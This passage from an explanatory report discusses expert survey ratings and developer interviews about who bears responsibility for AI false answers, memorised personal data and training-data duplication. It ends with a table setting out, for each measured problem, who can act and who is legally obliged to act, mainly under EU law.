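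Two of the 24 risks in the study are close to the subjects measured here. "False information" covers AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information. "Loss of privacy" covers systems that memorise and leak personal data or correctly infer it. None of the 24 risks is specifically about duplicated training data. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 71 claimed expertise in false information and 106 in loss of privacy.

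For each risk, they rated seven roles from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received the same for most risks. People affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly received 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues say deployers bear moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

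The experts also judged how much harm each risk would do by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. On average, they rated the severity of false information 3.44 out of 5, the fifth highest, and gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These figures are opinions about a very broad risk and are not derived from any hallucination rate. For loss of privacy, the experts considered the information sector, which includes publishing and telecommunications, among the most vulnerable and gave health care a vulnerability rating of 4.

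One expert compared AI developers with social media platforms, arguing that individuals are responsible for spreading false claims but the platforms are the best place to intervene. The argument is strong for a model that guesses when it should abstain, because one change in post-training can reach every application built on it. It is weaker when the error comes from an airline's outdated fare rule, which the model's developer cannot know about.

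### The case for making deployers responsible for privacy

An anonymous expert with experience on the deployer's side disagreed with placing the main responsibility for privacy on developers. The expert argued that the deployer decides what data to collect and why, chooses the model, negotiates the contract, sets access rights, decides how long to keep logs, and deals directly with the people whose data it uses. Model providers usually know little about what those people agreed to. The expert therefore held that responsibility should fall on whoever controls exposure and has the relationship with the person.

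Saeri and colleagues selected such comments partly because several experts shared the views in them, but do not say how many. The argument is convincing for the hardware shop's customer records, because the shop decides who may see them, but not for the forty directory pages. The shop had no relationship with the people listed there, and it had little control over the memorised numbers beyond choosing the model and filter.

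Another expert assigned little responsibility to users, because most people skip the terms and conditions and often have no choice but to accept them, and considered those who set the rules for such terms highly responsible. This dispute is also about control, since a user who can't refuse the terms has little power to prevent a leak.

The ratings can't resolve these disagreements, because Saeri and colleagues combined three things in one number. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists them as obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). A deployer with a strong obligation and little capability could get the same rating of 4 as a developer with a weak obligation and high capability. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters a great deal when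 a model has memorised someone's phone number.

Their definition of consensus also allows disagreement. It requires more than 60% of ratings to be at the median and at least 90% to be within one point of it. If the median is 4, some experts can consider a role only moderately responsible while others consider it primarily responsible.

The choice of experts may also have affected the results. Of the 227 who gave their type of organisation, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies, which received some of the highest ratings. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the data or the analysis. Banks often deploy AI, so they have an interest in how others divide the responsibility.

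The survey is therefore good evidence that many specialists want developers and regulators to take the lead, but it does not show that either group has agreed to do so, and the experts' ratings do not oblige them to.

### What European developers said

In 2024, Klymenko and colleagues interviewed 25 developers who would have to do much of this work. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems, and eleven added AI features to other products. The researchers asked them to rank five privacy risks by how urgent they were to address, with 1 as the most urgent.

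| Privacy risk | Ranked first by | Ranked last by | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through harmful applications | 7 | 5 | 2.72 |
| Poor data management | 7 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Memorisation and leakage | 7 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Unintended use of prompts and user data | 3 | 6 | 3.24 |
| Attacks that infer or reconstruct data | 1 | 4 | 3.28 |

Memorisation and leakage divided respondents most. Its average rank was 3.00, but seven ranked it first and six ranked it last. One developer thought that anyone who doesn't want a model to output personal details should simply not put them in. Another said that leakage was very hard for developers to control.

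Both may be right about their own jobs, because a team that selects the training data can remove a directory from it and a developer who adds a finished model to a product cannot. Klymenko and colleagues do not test whether the two kinds of developer gave different rankings, and with 25 people the comparison would be weak.

Some developers ranked memorisation lower because they thought solutions already existed. One said companies could manage it with differential privacy if they were not rushing to release their models. Seven of the 25 thought the most effective protection was to remove or clean sensitive data, but others warned that this is difficult with unstructured text. One participant observed that an end user usually can't tell a leak from a hallucination. Users' complaints therefore don't reliably show how often either happens, and someone with access to the true records has to check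 them.

Several participants were unsure what the law required of them. The interviews took place from June to August 2024, before the European Data Protection Board published its opinion and before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so some of that uncertainty may have eased since. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the sample may not represent European developers in general.

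### Where control and obligation part

The deployer generally has the power and accountability that a mitigation owner needs for a chatbot's own documents and customer records. The application developer may have to make the changes, but the deployer can require them by contract.

When the fault is in the model, the party held responsible may not be the one that can fix it. A deployer may have to compensate a customer for a false answer that only the provider could have made less likely through training. It may also have to assess whether a model is lawful without ever having seen its training data. A contract can help if it entitles the deployer to test results, counts of how often sensitive material is repeated in the training data, and a deadline for repairs, but a small shop has little power to negotiate these terms with a large provider.

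The provider can count and remove duplicates in its training data, but none of the texts described above creates a specific legal duty to do so. Privacy and copyright law may still give it a strong reason to act, because repetition makes a model more likely to memorise personal data and copyrighted text.

The table applies mainly to the EU, except where it names another jurisdiction. The evidence column describes what would show that someone had acted, which is often more than the law requires.

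| Measured problem | Who can act | Who is obliged to act | Evidence of action | Do control and obligation part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers from the model's memory | Provider, by training it to abstain; deployer, by restricting its use | Deployer, for what it tells customers (British Columbia tribunal); no set error rate for providers | Wrong answers and abstentions before and after the change, with the denominator stated | **Yes.** The deployer may pay for errors it cannot train away |
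| Answers that contradict the deployer's documents | Deployer and application developer | Deployer, on the same reasoning | Grounding and completeness scores on new questions | No |
| Leaks from customer records | Deployer and application developer | Deployer, under the GDPR | Access checks, leak rates by type of data, a retest with new prompts | Only if the deployer cannot make its developer act |
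| Personal details memorised in training | Provider; deployer can only filter them or change model | Provider, for lawful training; deployer, for assessing the model it uses | Extraction tests aimed at the most repeated details, with negative controls | **Yes.** The deployer must assess data it cannot inspect |
| Copyrighted text memorised in training | Provider | Provider, under the Munich ruling, now on appeal | Near-verbatim extraction rates for named works, with and without filters | **Yes,** if rights holders sue a company that only uses the model |
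| Duplicates in the training data | Provider's data team | Nobody specifically; NIST's recommendation is voluntary | Distribution of repetition counts, search settings and number of training passes | **Yes.** The provider has control without a specific duty |
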